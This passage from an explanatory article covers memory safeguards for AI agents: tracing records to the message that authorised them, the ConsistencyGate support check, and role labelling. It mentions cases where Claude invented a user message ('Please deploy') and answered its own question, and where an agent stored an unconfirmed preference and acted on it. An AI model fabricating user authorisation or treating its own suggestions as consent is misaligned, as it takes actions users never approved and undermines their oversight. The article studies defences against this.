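In a final test, Gemini wrote the memories and carried out the tasks, while Qwen3.7-Max traced each record to the message that best supported it. Software then labelled the record according to that message's role. A user's message could authorise an action. The assistant's statements counted as evidence of what it had said but not of what the user wanted, and claims from tools needed the user's approval. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of properly authorised tasks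 completed went from 139 to 140.

This is an impressive result, but it depends on the conversation's roles being labelled correctly. If Claude's invented "Please deploy" were labelled as the user's in the log, the software would give the highest authority to any preference based on it. The same would happen with an email that Grace pasted into her own message. The cases were also clear-cut, because the user either stated the whole claim or never adopted it, and none included a vague reply like Grace's "Thanks."

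### Checking a fact before saving it

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a check just before storage. A language model reads the candidate fact and its source text and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supports the fact. It does this $K$ times, and the software averages the scores:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

The recommended setting uses five ratings and saves a fact to memory only if their average, $\hat p$, is at least 0.7. A fact rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 averages 0.76, so it would be saved.

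The researchers took facts from two sets of real conversations and made a false copy of each fact by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. Without the check, half the saved facts were false. When Qwen2.5 32B did the check, 34.1% were false on the first set and 36.7% on the second. It also rejected 42% of the true facts on the first set, often because the speakers had only implied them or had spread them over several messages. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, 19.0% and 32.1% of the saved facts were false. On short synthetic texts, only 1.2% were false with Qwen.

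The check tests whether a text supports a claim, not who made the claim. It might reject "Grace prefers video interviews" after the first session, since Grace never said so, but Zhang and Li didn't test whether it catches errors about who said something. A false preference would pass the check if an invented user message supported it.

In the tests with real conversations, the check also looked for evidence in the agent's existing memory, where the researchers had already placed the true facts. In ordinary use, that memory could contain a false fact instead, so by Grace's second session, the first bad record could count as support for the next one. Asking the same model five times wouldn't correct that. On the synthetic texts, raising the number of ratings from one to ten improved accuracy by at most two percentage points.

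### Labels, exact words or a question

Keeping the source on every record would have prevented most of the trouble with Grace's interviews. The first record would have been "The agent suggested video interviews; Grace did not answer." In the second session, the memory writer would have had to trace the supposed preference back to that suggestion, without counting "Thanks" as agreement. Zhan and colleagues use a similar rule, basing a label on the message that establishes the whole claim rather than on whoever repeated it last.

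A label written into a record may not affect a model as a real chat role does. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared putting an operator's instruction in a real system or developer message with putting it in a user message and labelling it as the operator's. When the instruction came last, gpt-oss models followed the real developer message about 88% of the time and the labelled text 54% to 63% of the time. When it came first in tasks that used tools or wrote files, the real role was less effective than the label. The real role also placed the instruction next to the tool descriptions, which may explain part of that difference. Developers therefore need to test their labels on the model and tasks they will use.

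If the store also kept the exact words, the record of Grace's first conversation would show that the agent asked a question and she didn't answer, even if the summary was wrong. But the store has to keep neighbouring messages together, because a search that returned only the question wouldn't show that she hadn't answered it. Exact storage would also preserve an invented user message, so the harness needs a separate record of what Grace sent from her device to detect one.

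Of these remedies, only asking the user can establish what Grace wants if she has never said. The question has to be neutral, because if the agent says "I've set it up by video, as you prefer", she is more likely to thank it than correct it. Her answer should also come through a channel the model can't write to, such as a button whose click the harness records. Otherwise, the agent might answer its own question, as Claude did with Dwyer's flights.

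An agent that asks too many questions would be tiresome, and people may start approving its requests without reading them. It makes sense for the agent to ask only before actions that rely on an unconfirmed record and are hard to undo. Grace could easily change one video call herself, so the agent needn't have asked about that, but it should have asked before sending the finalists their invitations.
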